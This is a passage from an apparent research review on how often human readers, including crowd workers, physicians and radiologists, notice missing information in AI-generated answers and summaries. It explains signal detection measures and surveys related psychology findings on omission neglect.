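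A single study can measure both spontaneous and prompted noticing if it orders its measures from least to most leading. Readers do the task, then comment freely, then answer a question about gaps. Every answer after that question is prompted, so researchers may get only one or a few clean observations of spontaneous noticing from each person and have to recruit many more people.

### Separating ability from suspicion

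Researchers can calculate two rates from readers' judgements of a set of answers. The *hit rate* is the share of incomplete answers that a reader flags as incomplete. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of complete answers that the reader wrongly flags. A high hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a reader who flags every answer has a hit rate of 100%.

Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, combines the two. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that it can apply in any area of psychology where people must tell two types of stimulus apart. Suppose that every answer gives the reader some feeling of incompleteness, which varies from answer to answer but is stronger on average when something is missing. The reader says "incomplete" whenever the feeling passes a certain threshold.

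*Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average feeling for incomplete answers and the average for complete ones, in units of their spread. *Response bias*, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Researchers estimate both from the hit and false-alarm rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

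The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means the reader can't tell the two kinds of answer apart. A positive c means the reader is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means the reader flags readily. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models choose to act, gives the same formulas and interprets a positive c the same way.

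Suppose reader A flags 60% of incomplete answers and 40% of complete ones. The z values are 0.25 and −0.25, so d′ is 0.51 and c is 0. Reader B flags 80% of incomplete answers and 63% of complete ones. The z values are 0.84 and 0.33, so d′ is again 0.51, but c is −0.59. B flags more of the incomplete answers only because B is more willing to flag any answer. The table adds reader C, who has the same sensitivity but rarely flags anything, and shows what would happen if each reader read 100 answers, 10 of them incomplete.

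| Reader | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 | 6 | 36 | 14% |
| B | 80% | 63% | 0.51 | −0.59 | 8 | 57 | 12% |
| C | 22% | 10% | 0.51 | 1.03 | 2 | 9 | 20% |

A reader who flagged answers at random would be right 10% of the time, so A's 14% is a small improvement. This percentage depends heavily on how common gaps are. If half of the answers were incomplete, as they might be in a laboratory test, 60% of A's flags would be right. Overall accuracy is also a poor summary. A judges 60 of the 100 answers correctly, while someone who never flags anything judges 90 correctly but finds no gaps.

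None of the three readers would be much use as a safeguard. For half of A's flags to be right while A still found the same six gaps, A's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 40% to just under 7%. That requires a d′ of about 1.75, more than three times A's actual figure.

The formulas assume that the feeling of incompleteness follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of answer, which may not be true. They also fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of answers, so ten flags out of ten become 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used this correction when measuring how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones.

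The distinction between d′ and c matters most when researchers test a remedy. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a training session that used 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones. Analysts might just have learned to say "AI" more often. But d′ rose by 0.36, while c moved by a small and statistically insignificant 0.12, so they had become better at telling the images apart. Training people to look for omissions could also just make them report omissions more often, and hit rates alone can't rule that out.

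### Naming the gap

A reader can correctly flag an answer as incomplete for the wrong reason, so researchers also need to score whether the reader identifies what is missing. In an example from Martin-Boyle and colleagues, an AI system described how a team tested its microphones before putting them into use. A model developer labelled the answer as lacking detail and missing crucial information, while the scientist who had worked on the project named the test it left out and explained that most of the lessons for improving the equipment had come from that test. Both would have given the same response to a yes-or-no question about whether anything was missing.

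*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) shows how strict scoring can work, though its reviewers were language models. The researchers deleted two items from each list of correct answers and counted a deletion as found only if the model named the missing item. They also gave the models complete lists and counted how many items each one wrongly tried to add. The largest model found 37.5% of the deleted items, compared with 14.8% for a medium-sized one. But it also proposed an average of 5.46 unnecessary additions to complete lists, compared with 1.18 for the medium-sized model, so some of its apparent skill may have come from suggesting more items.

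People could do the same by listing every side effect they can think of. In a test with human readers, markers can compare each gap a reader names with the list of required facts, without knowing which version that reader saw. They can count "it should mention kidney damage" as correct, "it should say more about side effects" as partial and "it should give the price" as wrong. Any gaps that readers name in complete answers count as false alarms.

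Researchers can also measure how sure readers are, for instance by asking them for the probability that an answer is missing something important. Readers are well calibrated if 70% of the answers they give a 70% chance of being incomplete are incomplete. Measured calibration again depends on how many gaps the test contains. If half of the test answers are incomplete, people with sensible expectations from ordinary use will look underconfident unless the researchers tell them the proportion, which is another prompt to look for gaps.

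Calibration is different from how well a reader's confidence separates correct judgements from wrong ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes a standard way to measure this separation. Researchers choose a cut-off for "high confidence", compare the share of correct judgements above it with the share of wrong judgements above it, and repeat this with other cut-offs. If the two shares are always equal, the reader's confidence carries no information about whether a judgement is correct. A related measure, meta-d′, puts the result on the same scale as d′. The separation matters for safety because a reader who wrongly thinks an answer is complete but feels unsure may still ask a pharmacist.

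### How many readers and questions

A test with few answers per reader can miss large differences between readers. If reader A judged 20 incomplete answers and flagged 12, the 60% hit rate would have a 95% margin of error of about 21 percentage points, so the test could not reliably distinguish A from B. More answers per reader would narrow the margin, but each one gives the reader another chance to work out what the test is about. For spontaneous noticing, it is usually better to test many people briefly and estimate the rates for the whole group.

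A large number of readers can't make up for a small number of questions. A thousand people who read the ibuprofen answer would give a precise estimate for one missing fact, but that fact might be unusually obvious or unusually obscure. The analysis therefore has to treat both readers and questions as samples, and allow for differences between readers and between questions. Fox and colleagues calculate margins of error by resampling whole consultations, because notes from the same consultation share a transcript and a list of facts. Song and colleagues had 300 unaided notes but only six physicians and 50 cases, so their statistical model of writing time allowed for differences between physicians and between cases.

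The choice of questions also affects the results. The Decoder reports that HealthBench Professional overrepresents the most difficult conversations by a factor of 3.5, and Zheng and colleagues removed cases on which models had scored above 50%. Difficult cases are useful for comparing AI systems, but they don't show how often answers leave something out in ordinary use. To estimate what share of a reader's flags would be correct in ordinary use, researchers need a random sample of everyday questions.

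Researchers should also test readers who differ in what they know, and report results for pharmacists and patients separately, because an average over both groups would not describe either one well. In Seoul, the one physician who left the invented splint and dressing in the note was the least experienced of the six. Inexperience may well be the reason, but six physicians and one invented item are too few to tell.

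## How often do people notice when they are tested?

In the studies that come closest to such a test, readers caught on average between a quarter and just over 60% of the omissions. Almost all of these readers were doctors, and most were checking the text because researchers had asked them to. The closest evidence on people without special training comes from an experiment with one-sided answers, in which readers rated an answer lower when viewpoints were missing. The experiment does not show what share of readers noticed the omission.

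### Ordinary readers and missing viewpoints

In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) asked 27 people to judge answers like those a search chatbot gives. They recruited these readers in the United States in September and October 2023 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They expected untrained readers to miss the flaws.

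The ten questions all had more than one side, such as whether social security can be fixed, whether algorithms are biased against people of colour, and how Watergate affected Nixon's legacy. For each question, the researchers had GPT-3.5 summarise five relevant passages, then edited the summary by hand into three versions. The first covered several views equally, the second named several but developed only one, and the third gave a single view.

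In the Watergate example, the balanced answer described how the scandal damaged Nixon's reputation and how it partly recovered in later years, when people came to see him as an elder statesman. The version that developed one view focused on the damage but mentioned in passing that he created the Environmental Protection Agency. The single-view version described only the damage, so its readers would not learn that his reputation had partly recovered.

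For each question, three PhD students then read the background material and rated the versions. The researchers dropped two of the original twelve questions because the ratings didn't match what they had intended, for example when an answer meant to be balanced seemed too narrow.

Each of the 27 readers saw one version of each answer, which gave 270 judgements, nine per version. After each answer, readers showed they had read it by choosing the best of three one-sentence summaries, and said how familiar they were with the topic. They then used four-point scales to rate the diversity of the views, how openly the answer set them out, its balance, and their own satisfaction. Finally, they had to explain their satisfaction rating in their own words.

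The ratings did track the missing viewpoints. Which version people read had a medium effect on their ratings of diversity and openness, and a small effect on their ratings of balance. Łajewska and colleagues count an effect as medium if it accounts for 6 to 14% of the variation in ratings, and small if it accounts for 1 to 6%. Most of the variation therefore came from something else, such as differences between readers.

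These effects are differences between averages, so they don't show how often readers noticed a flaw. A small drop in everyone's ratings could produce much the same average as a large drop in a few readers' ratings. The written comments allow a rough check. Readers complained of a lack of diversity in 64 of the 270 comments. Even if all 64 were about the 180 answers that had one of the two flaws, readers made this complaint about at most 36% of the flawed answers. They also mentioned bias in 25 comments and imbalance in 22, though some of these comments may overlap. Readers may also have noticed a flaw but written about something else.

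The experiment doesn't show whether readers can distinguish a view that an answer mentions but neglects from one it never mentions. It had only three versions, too few to separate the effects of diversity, balance and their combination. This probably explains the p-value of 1.000 for balance alone in the results table, which would normally mean no sign of any effect.

Readers who said they knew a topic well did not rate answers about it differently from those who said they didn't. This is weak evidence that knowledge doesn't help, because there were only 27 people and they judged their own familiarity. The analysis also tested whether familiarity changed how strongly missing views affected readers' diversity ratings. The p-value was 0.056, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05, so a larger study might well find an effect.

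Readers tended to be more satisfied with answers they thought were more balanced. The correlation was 0.785, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, compared with 0.727 for openness and 0.720 for diversity. But these figures only relate readers' opinions to each other. A reader who mistook a lopsided answer for a balanced one would probably have been satisfied with it too, and one who simply liked an answer may have rated it highly on every scale.

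This study measured how well readers notice flaws when prompted. They could see from the rating scales that diversity and balance mattered, and after the first answer they knew what they would be judging in the other nine. The flaws were also deliberately easy to see, and Łajewska and colleagues acknowledge that in real conversations "such errors are likely to be much harder to identify". Someone reading a chatbot's answer at home would probably notice less.

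### The same experiment with false facts

Łajewska and colleagues ran a parallel study of commission errors with 96 readers, ten other questions and 960 judgements. Each answer either was accurate or contained false or unsupported statements, and it came with or without a source. One question was where to combine hiking with Malbec wine. The accurate answer recommended Mendoza in Argentina, while the false one recommended Penedès in Spain, which doesn't produce Malbec. The false answer described the region's "exceptional Malbec wine production" and linked to a real page about wine tours there.

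In the text, the researchers report that none of these changes had a statistically significant effect on readers' ratings, and they conclude that users cannot recognise factual errors. But their table gives a p-value of 0.014 for the effect of real accuracy on perceived accuracy. This is below their cut-off of 0.05, so a difference this large would be unusual if readers could not tell true answers from false ones. The effect was too slight to count even as "small", and it varied with the question. A fairer conclusion is that readers had a slight ability to detect false statements on some questions. Neither false statements nor a missing or invalid source made a detectable difference to readers' confidence or satisfaction.

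Readers thus responded more to missing viewpoints than to false facts. Sample size can't explain the difference, because the study of false facts had many more participants. A better explanation is that readers need different knowledge to notice each flaw. Anyone can see that an answer about a public controversy presents only one side, but recognizing that Malbec from Penedès is an error requires knowing Spanish wine. The missing kidney warning in the ibuprofen example is more like the Malbec error, because nothing in the reply suggests that kidneys are relevant. The result for missing viewpoints may therefore not hold for missing facts.

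The comments in the study of false facts also offer limited evidence of something close to spontaneous noticing. None of the study's scales mentioned completeness, yet 156 of the 960 comments (16%) said that information was missing or incomplete. The researchers had not planted omissions in these answers, so there is no way to tell how many complaints were justified or how many gaps went unmentioned. In 96 of the 156 cases, the reader still gave one of the two higher satisfaction ratings.

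### Doctors editing draft messages

Doctors in the United States increasingly use AI to draft replies to messages that patients send through online health records. In a study separate from the audit of AI scribes described earlier, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch mistakes in these drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area took part. Each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit every reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts had serious flaws.

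Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts. Two contained commission errors, since one misspelled the name of a medicine and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not flag urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general information about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Neither the third nor the fourth warned the reader to get urgent care, which is an omission when judged by the decision the patient or parent had to make. The fourth is also close to a commission error, because a reply about stomach viruses implies that the child has one.

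PcMED Project reports that the 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average. Each of the four flaws was missed by at least 13 physicians, and one physician corrected all four. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis omission.

Neither account gives the number of physicians who caught each of the other three flaws, but we can estimate it from the totals. Twenty physicians had four flawed drafts each, for a total of 80 chances to catch a flaw, and an average miss rate of 66.6% leaves about 27 catches. Subtracting the five for ketoacidosis leaves about 22 across three drafts, or roughly seven each. Seven is also the most that 13 misses out of 20 would allow. Those counts would give an average miss rate of 67.5%, slightly above the published 66.6%, so the published figures aren't exactly consistent and the estimate may be off by one or so.

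For each flawed draft, seven to nine physicians (35–45%) sent it unchanged. At least 13 missed each flaw, so at least four must have edited the draft without fixing the flaw. Editing a draft is therefore poor evidence that someone has checked it for important flaws.

The physicians knew they were reviewing drafts but were not asked what was missing, so the test is closer to ordinary use than one in which people mark omissions. However, it measured corrections, which are only a rough guide to noticing. A physician who spotted the misspelled medicine may have thought it too trivial to fix. Neither account includes how often physicians made unnecessary changes to the 14 sound drafts, so their hits can't be compared with a false-alarm rate.

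Biro and colleagues suggest that the sound drafts may have made physicians less vigilant. If so, they might catch even fewer flaws in a real inbox where serious flaws are rarer than four in 18 drafts. But the patients were fictitious, and physicians may take more care when a real child is ill. In a survey after the task, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

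### Clinicians comparing a summary with its source

A reader who has the source has the best chance of finding an omission. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested such readers in *CARE*, while developing software that points out possible errors in medical summaries. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 summaries of consultations or hospital stays, written by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In 38 of the 75 reviews, they worked without the software. They read the source and the summary, highlighted every source sentence they considered important but missing, and edited the summary.

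The model made these omissions itself, so the researchers needed an answer key. They had GPT-5 pick out the important sentences in the source, using a human-written summary as a guide. GPT-5 then identified which of those sentences the AI summary failed to cover. The unaided clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions on this list (95% interval 41 to 60%). They spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each summary, much longer than a reader is likely to spend checking a chatbot's answer.

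One of the three people found 70% of the omissions, another 63% and the third only 20%. With so few people, replacing one of them could have changed the average a lot. All three were also co-authors of the paper, so they knew what the study was for.

The clinicians marked about 33 sentences per review, and only 15.2% of their highlights matched GPT-5's list. They may have marked too much, or the list may have been too short. In a separate check, two clinicians labelled omissions sentence by sentence. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.85 with each other on hospital records and 0.72 on consultations. Their scores with GPT-5 were 0.80 and 0.66. GPT-5's list was therefore fairly close to what a careful clinician would produce, so its gaps probably don't explain most of the unmatched highlights.

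Highlighting so many sentences inflated the clinicians' hit rate of 50.4%. If the documents in the unaided reviews were typical of the two collections they came from, they averaged about 90 sentences. Someone who highlighted 33 of 90 sentences at random would find about 37% of the omissions. By this rough estimate, the clinicians did about 13 percentage points better than chance.

### Radiologists checking reports

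Radiologists have scored higher in some tests, perhaps because the errors were ones a proofreader could spot. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, describes a study in which Gertz and colleagues planted errors in 200 radiology reports, including omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions between left and right. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, while a group of less senior specialists and trainees found 80.0%. The review doesn't give a separate rate for omissions, and a radiologist could score well by catching the spelling mistakes while missing many of the omissions.

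Experience seems to help people notice errors. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* compared an AI model with 12 radiologists on Chinese emergency reports. The trainees found 51.6% and 53.1% of the errors, while the more senior radiologists found between 68.8% and 93.8%. These figures again combine different types of error.

Shen and colleagues reported in 2026 that individual radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of omissions, with an average of 61.8%. They also tested 12 radiologists, quite possibly in the same experiment. The omissions were missing words that a reader could detect from the rest of the report, as in "no fracture of the left". But a report that never mentions a small tumour can read perfectly well, and a radiologist would need the scan to know that anything was missing. The 61.8% is therefore probably too high for omissions in AI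 answers, which rarely contain broken sentences.

False alarms were rare in one study that counted them. For *RadMatch* (2026), a test set for software that grades radiology reports, four radiologists logged the errors in reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted. Two of them read each report. In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, they logged three errors and considered none of them significant. At most about 9% of those readings therefore contained a false alarm.

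Omissions were 9% of all the errors that these radiologists logged, and invented findings were 57%. These shares also depend on how many errors of each type the researchers planted, so they don't show that the radiologists overlooked omissions. The researchers had intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists rated 71% of the invented findings as insignificant. A test that scores readers on planted errors can therefore penalise them for ignoring something that a specialist would also ignore.

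### The results side by side

The table brings together the human results. "Not reported" means that the published accounts used here give no figure.

| Test | Readers | Task | Source to hand | Omissions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łajewska and colleagues | 27 crowd workers | Rate diversity, balance and satisfaction | No | Not reported; average ratings fell when views were missing | Not reported |
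| Biro and colleagues, from Medical Economics | 20 primary care physicians | Edit draft replies before sending | The patient's message | 25% for ketoacidosis, at most 35% for the blood clot | Not reported |
| Bedi and colleagues | 3 clinicians | Mark important content missing from a summary | Yes | 50.4% | Rate not reported; about 85% of highlights did not match the answer key |
| Shen and colleagues | 12 radiologists | Check reports for errors | Not reported | 61.8% on average, for gaps visible in the text | Not reported |
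| Gertz and colleagues, from *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* | Radiologists of differing seniority | Find several types of planted error | Not reported | Not reported; 80 to 89% of all errors | Not reported |
| *RadMatch* | 4 radiologists | Log errors in reports | Not reported | Not reported | 3 errors logged in 32 readings of reports without planted errors |

Readers noticed omissions least often when nobody asked about them, more often when they had the source and were told to mark omissions, and most often when the text itself made it clear that something was missing. That order makes sense, but the studies also differ in their readers, texts and the seriousness of the omissions, and any of these differences could have produced the same pattern.

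No row has both a hit rate for omissions and a matching false-alarm rate, so we can't calculate d′, the measure of how well readers separate incomplete answers from complete ones, for any of these results. Combining rates from different rows would be a mistake. For instance, we can't infer from the four radiologists' low false-alarm rate how often the 20 physicians would have changed a sound draft.

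### Do people miss omissions more often than false statements?

Several researchers think omissions may be particularly hard to notice. In *For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent instead of correcting what is present. The reasoning is plausible, but the few direct comparisons do not clearly support it.

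Biro's test had two omissions and two commission errors. If the estimate of seven catches for each of the other drafts is right, physicians caught about 12 of 40 omissions (30%) and about 14 of 40 commission errors (35%). This gap could easily be chance. The 95% interval is about 11% to 47% for five catches out of 20, and about 18% to 57% for seven out of 20, so omissions could be much harder to catch than commission errors, or somewhat easier.

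Researchers would need about 330 independent judgements of each type of error to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 25% and 35%. They would also need more than two examples of each type, since a misspelled medicine name is easy to overlook for reasons that don't apply to outdated vaccine advice.

The clinicians who worked with Bedi and colleagues also did about equally well on omissions and unsupported sentences. Without help, they highlighted 50.4% of omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the sentences that had no support in the source. But an edit doesn't always show that a clinician noticed an error. One clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch, which could have removed a false sentence without anybody noticing that it was false. The instructions also told clinicians to look for missing content, which may have helped them find omissions they would otherwise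 have missed.

In contrast, readers in the study by Łajewska and colleagues responded more to missing viewpoints than to false facts. But as the Malbec example shows, readers needed specialist knowledge to notice the false facts, and mostly didn't need it to notice the missing viewpoints. A fair comparison would use omissions and false facts that take the same knowledge to notice. For example, one answer about ibuprofen could leave out the kidney risk, and another could include the false claim that ibuprofen doesn't affect the kidneys. None of these studies paired its errors in this way.

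They also can't rule out that omissions are harder to catch mainly when nobody has told the reader to look for them. A knowledgeable reader may react to a false statement without intending to check anything, because the statement is on the page. Instructions to search for gaps could remove most of that difference, and the two types of error would then look equally hard to catch in a test such as Bedi's. To find out, researchers would have to vary both the type of error and the instructions in one experiment.

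When a text contains more omissions than false statements, more omissions will remain after review even if people catch both equally often. In Draper and colleagues' audit of seven AI scribes, omissions made up about 84% of the errors. If a doctor reviewing notes like these caught a third of each type of error, about 56 omissions and 11 other errors would remain out of every 100 errors.

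## Why is missing information hard to notice?

Readers notice that something is missing only when they compare a text with what they expect it to contain. That expectation may come from the question, the usual form of such texts or knowledge of the subject. Most cooks would notice if a bread recipe left out the oven temperature, because recipes normally give one. An answer about ibuprofen has no such fixed form, so readers would expect a warning about kidneys only if they knew the subject.

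Psychologists and economists have studied missing information with pigeons, car buyers and mock jurors. They mostly measured what their subjects learned, judged or chose when something was absent, and seldom whether the subjects noticed that it was missing.

### Learning from an absence

People and animals learn more easily from the presence of a feature than from its absence, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. Around 1970, Jenkins and Sainsbury trained pigeons to peck a lighted key for food. On some trials the key had a black dot on it. Some birds got food for pecking only when the dot was present, and others only when it was absent. Both groups saw the same displays, which were equally informative, but the birds that got food when the dot was present learned the difference much better.

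The effect also appears in people. In *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature in Feature-Positive and Feature-Negative* (1986), McCann, Dykeman and colleagues gave adults cards on which a pair of letters sometimes matched. Those who had to respond when the letters matched solved the task in significantly fewer trials than those who had to respond when they didn't. Tufts University's *Concepts* describes a classroom version in which students choose between two numbers and find out immediately whether they were right. Most discover the rule within ten trials when it depends on something present, but almost nobody does within twenty when it depends on something absent.

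Vision has a similar asymmetry. People find a circle with a line through it just as fast among many plain circles as among few. But when they look for a plain circle among circles with lines, each extra circle adds to the search time. The line stands out, whereas finding the circle without one seems to require checking the circles one by one.

An absence can still be easy to learn from if the missing thing is conspicuous. In one experiment with pigeons, the usual effect appeared when the feature covered 0.5% of the display and reversed when it covered 7%. By analogy, readers of an answer might notice a missing section on side effects more easily than a missing six-word condition.

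The pigeons and students found out after each trial whether they had been right, which made all of these tasks easier in one respect than reading a chatbot's answer. A patient who takes ibuprofen and comes to no harm never learns that the answer should have mentioned the risk to the kidneys.

### Judging from what is listed

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one for a car that won't start. Some participants saw six named problems, such as a weak battery or a defective fuel system, and a seventh branch for "all other problems", and estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each. Other participants saw a tree with only three of the named problems. They should have put all the failures from the missing branches under "all other problems", but they assigned many of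 them to the three problems they could see.

Consumer researchers use the term *omission neglect* for the same tendency to judge from the information given without allowing for what is missing. *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) adapted the fault-tree method to cars. In the study, 98 business students read praise for three features of a car, such as its reliability, and then divided 100% between features according to their importance. One group's form listed those three features and "all other attributes", while the other group's form also listed six more features.

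The group with the short form gave the three described features 80.8% of the weight, leaving 19.2% for everything else about a car. The group with the long form gave those three features 34.7%, leaving 65.3%. The group with the short form also rated the car higher, at 1.65 compared with 0.31 on a scale from −4 to +4.

The percentages probably exaggerate the neglect. Dividing the weight evenly between the lines on the form would give the three features 75% on the short form and 30% on the long one, which is close to what the students did. Some of them may have done roughly this, and so may the people who saw the fault trees. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers found a similar pattern without a form.

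In that experiment, 171 students read four comments about a bicycle. Some read about its cornering, comfort, frame and styling, and others about its components, weight, warranty and ride. The researchers then took the comments away and asked which features matter most when judging any bicycle. Students named an average of 2.25 of the four features they had read about, but only 1.23 of the four that the other students had read about. The comments had influenced their idea of what a good description should cover. A reader of the ibuprofen reply could similarly conclude that safety depends mainly on dose and food, which would make the reply look complete.

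Readers may also assume that anyone who answers a question will mention what matters, as people normally do in conversation. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues doubt that this explanation is sufficient, because students who knew a lot about bicycles favoured the features in the description less than other students did. But knowledgeable people may start with the same assumption and be better at noticing when a speaker has left out something important.

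Missing information sometimes counts against a product. In *More than Meets the Eye* (1985), people judged televisions described in varying detail and liked a television less when more information was missing. If each person saw both full and sparse descriptions, the full ones would have shown what the sparse ones lacked. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why people allow for missing information in some experiments and not in others. In one of their own experiments, students no longer favoured a car's listed features when they read about it alongside a second car described by different features.

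Whether people notice a gap also depends on the situation. *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* reports that people are more likely to detect omissions without prompting when they are judging something near rather than distant, and when they are thinking concretely rather than abstractly. Someone about to take a tablet may therefore be more likely to notice a gap than someone reading out of general interest.

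People who notice a gap do not always look for the missing information. *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* (Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney, 2026) describes how consumers who realise that a description is incomplete often fill the gap with a guess. The guess then feels like knowledge, so they become more confident. A reader might notice that the reply never mentions blood pressure tablets and infer that they can't be important.

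### Having half the arguments

Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) ran the largest experiment on whether people feel they have enough information, reported in *The illusion of information adequacy*. In June 2023, they recruited 1,261 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for online studies. All of them read an article about an invented school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another or stay where it was and hope for rain, and either choice carried risks.

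A control group of 252 people read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Two other groups read the neutral point and the arguments for only one side, which was merging for 503 people and staying separate for 506. Nobody told these two groups that their article was one-sided. Everyone then recommended what the school board should do.

| Arguments in the article | Recommended merging | Average guess of how many people would agree |
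|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 55% | 62% |
| For merging only | about 88% | 68% |
| For staying separate only | about 23% | 65% |

The researchers then asked the control group and half of the readers with one-sided articles how adequate their information was. The average ratings of people with all the arguments and people with half of them differed by 0.00 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.02) on a scale with a top score of 1. The groups also felt equally competent to decide. People with half the arguments were more confident in their recommendation (71 out of 100, compared with 65).

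The scale is a rough measure of whether anything seemed to be missing, because only one of its five items concerned the quantity of information. The others were about whether the information was relevant, important, believable and trustworthy, and an article can be all of those things and still be one-sided. The participants felt that they knew enough to decide, which is different from believing that nothing was missing. Every group put its remaining questions about the school at around the middle of a 100-point scale, and average curiosity about a second article was 70 out of 100.

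The other half of the readers with one-sided articles read a second article, with the arguments they had not seen, and made a new recommendation before answering these questions. Gehlbach and colleagues had expected first impressions to persist, as they had in a well-known study of attitudes to capital punishment. Most people kept their original recommendation, including 64% of those who first read the case for merging and 68% of those who first read the case for staying separate. But about a third changed their minds, and average confidence fell from 71 to 67.

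The researchers also report that support for merging in these groups ended up close to that in the control group. If they combined the two groups for this comparison, it provides little evidence that the second article had an effect. Before reading it, one group was at about 88% and the other at about 23%, so their average was already about 55%, the same as the control group. The number of people who changed their minds is better evidence that the missing arguments mattered. The researchers acknowledge that people may be less willing to change their minds about subjects on which they already have strong views.

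They also discuss the objection that the result is obvious, since the readers couldn't have known that half the arguments were missing. They reply that people outside the laboratory are often in the same position. That is a fair defence of the experiment's realism, but the experiment still can't show whether readers would have allowed for the missing arguments if they had known about them.

### Knowing that something is missing

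Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students summaries of six legal disputes. In one, a drugstore had a union representative arrested for trespassing when he insisted on talking to staff on the shop floor, and he sued for false arrest. Some students read the background and both sides' arguments, then voted. Others read the background and one side's arguments, or the background alone. All of them predicted how many of 20 fully informed jurors had sided with the plaintiff.

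The researchers made it as easy as possible for students to allow for the side they hadn't seen. They told students repeatedly that the jurors had read both sides, and that each student had been given one at random. The arguments added no facts to the background and were easy to predict from it. For example, anyone who read that the union representative had talked to staff on the floor for three years could guess that the store would point to its contract, because the background said that the contract allowed the restriction.

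Students still leaned towards the side they had read. On average, they predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff after reading only the plaintiff's arguments and 9.5 after reading only the defendant's. Those who had read both predicted 11.3. In another experiment, 203 students watched actors argue two of the cases on video for about four minutes a side, and the gap grew. Their predictions were 12.6 after the plaintiff's case, 7.7 after the defendant's and 9.9 after both.

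Students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. Those who had seen only one side should have given wider ranges, because they also had to guess the other side's case. Their ranges were slightly narrower, averaging 10.4 votes for the written cases and 7.9 for the videos, compared with 11.1 and 8.6 for students who had seen both sides. Brenner and colleagues suggest that confidence depends on how well the available information fits together. One side's arguments fit together better than both sides' arguments do. This could also explain why people with half the arguments about the school were more confident than people with all of them.

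These students knew that something was missing but didn't allow for it, apparently because most of them hadn't considered the other side. They didn't seem to think it was weak. When the researchers asked another group how strong it was likely to be, the average rating was just below "equal", and just answering that question reduced the bias by more than half.

The bias was greatest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, and small when the jurors were nearly unanimous. Leaving a weak minority view out of an AI answer may therefore do little harm to a reader's judgement, but leaving out one side of an evenly balanced dispute could change it a great deal.

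Economists have found similar neglect when participants had money at stake. In *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), Benjamin Enke asked people to estimate an average from a set of numbers, some of which were hidden. The hidden numbers tended to contradict the person's first clue. Participants could have worked this out from the rules and corrected for it, but a substantial share averaged only the numbers they could see. Enke varied the task and found signs that many participants had not thought of the hidden numbers at all, and that this happened more often when the problem was more complex.

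Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin studied deliberate silence in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. A second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was more accurate. A player with a 5 should reveal it, so silence suggests 4 or less. A player with a 4 should then reveal it too, and if both players keep reasoning this way, only a player with a 1 has no reason to speak. In practice, first players hid low numbers, and second players often guessed too high when told nothing, unless they had received repeated feedback.

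Both experiments infer neglect from choices, so a participant who thought hard about the hidden numbers but miscalculated would look much like one who forgot them, although Enke's variations help to tell the two apart. The findings also apply only partly to AI answers, because the players in the disclosure game had a known motive for silence. If a chatbot doesn't mention kidneys, it may have left out a risk or there may be no risk to mention, so even a sceptical reader can't conclude that there is one.

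### What prior knowledge adds

The clearest evidence that expectations matter comes from a study of children, *Sins of omission* (2014). Hyowon Gweon and colleagues let six- and seven-year-olds play with a toy until they knew what it could do. Some had a toy with several functions, while others had one that looked the same but had only one function. The children then watched a teacher demonstrate a single function and rated the teacher. Those who knew about the other functions gave lower ratings. Both groups saw the same demonstration, so the difference came from what the children knew.

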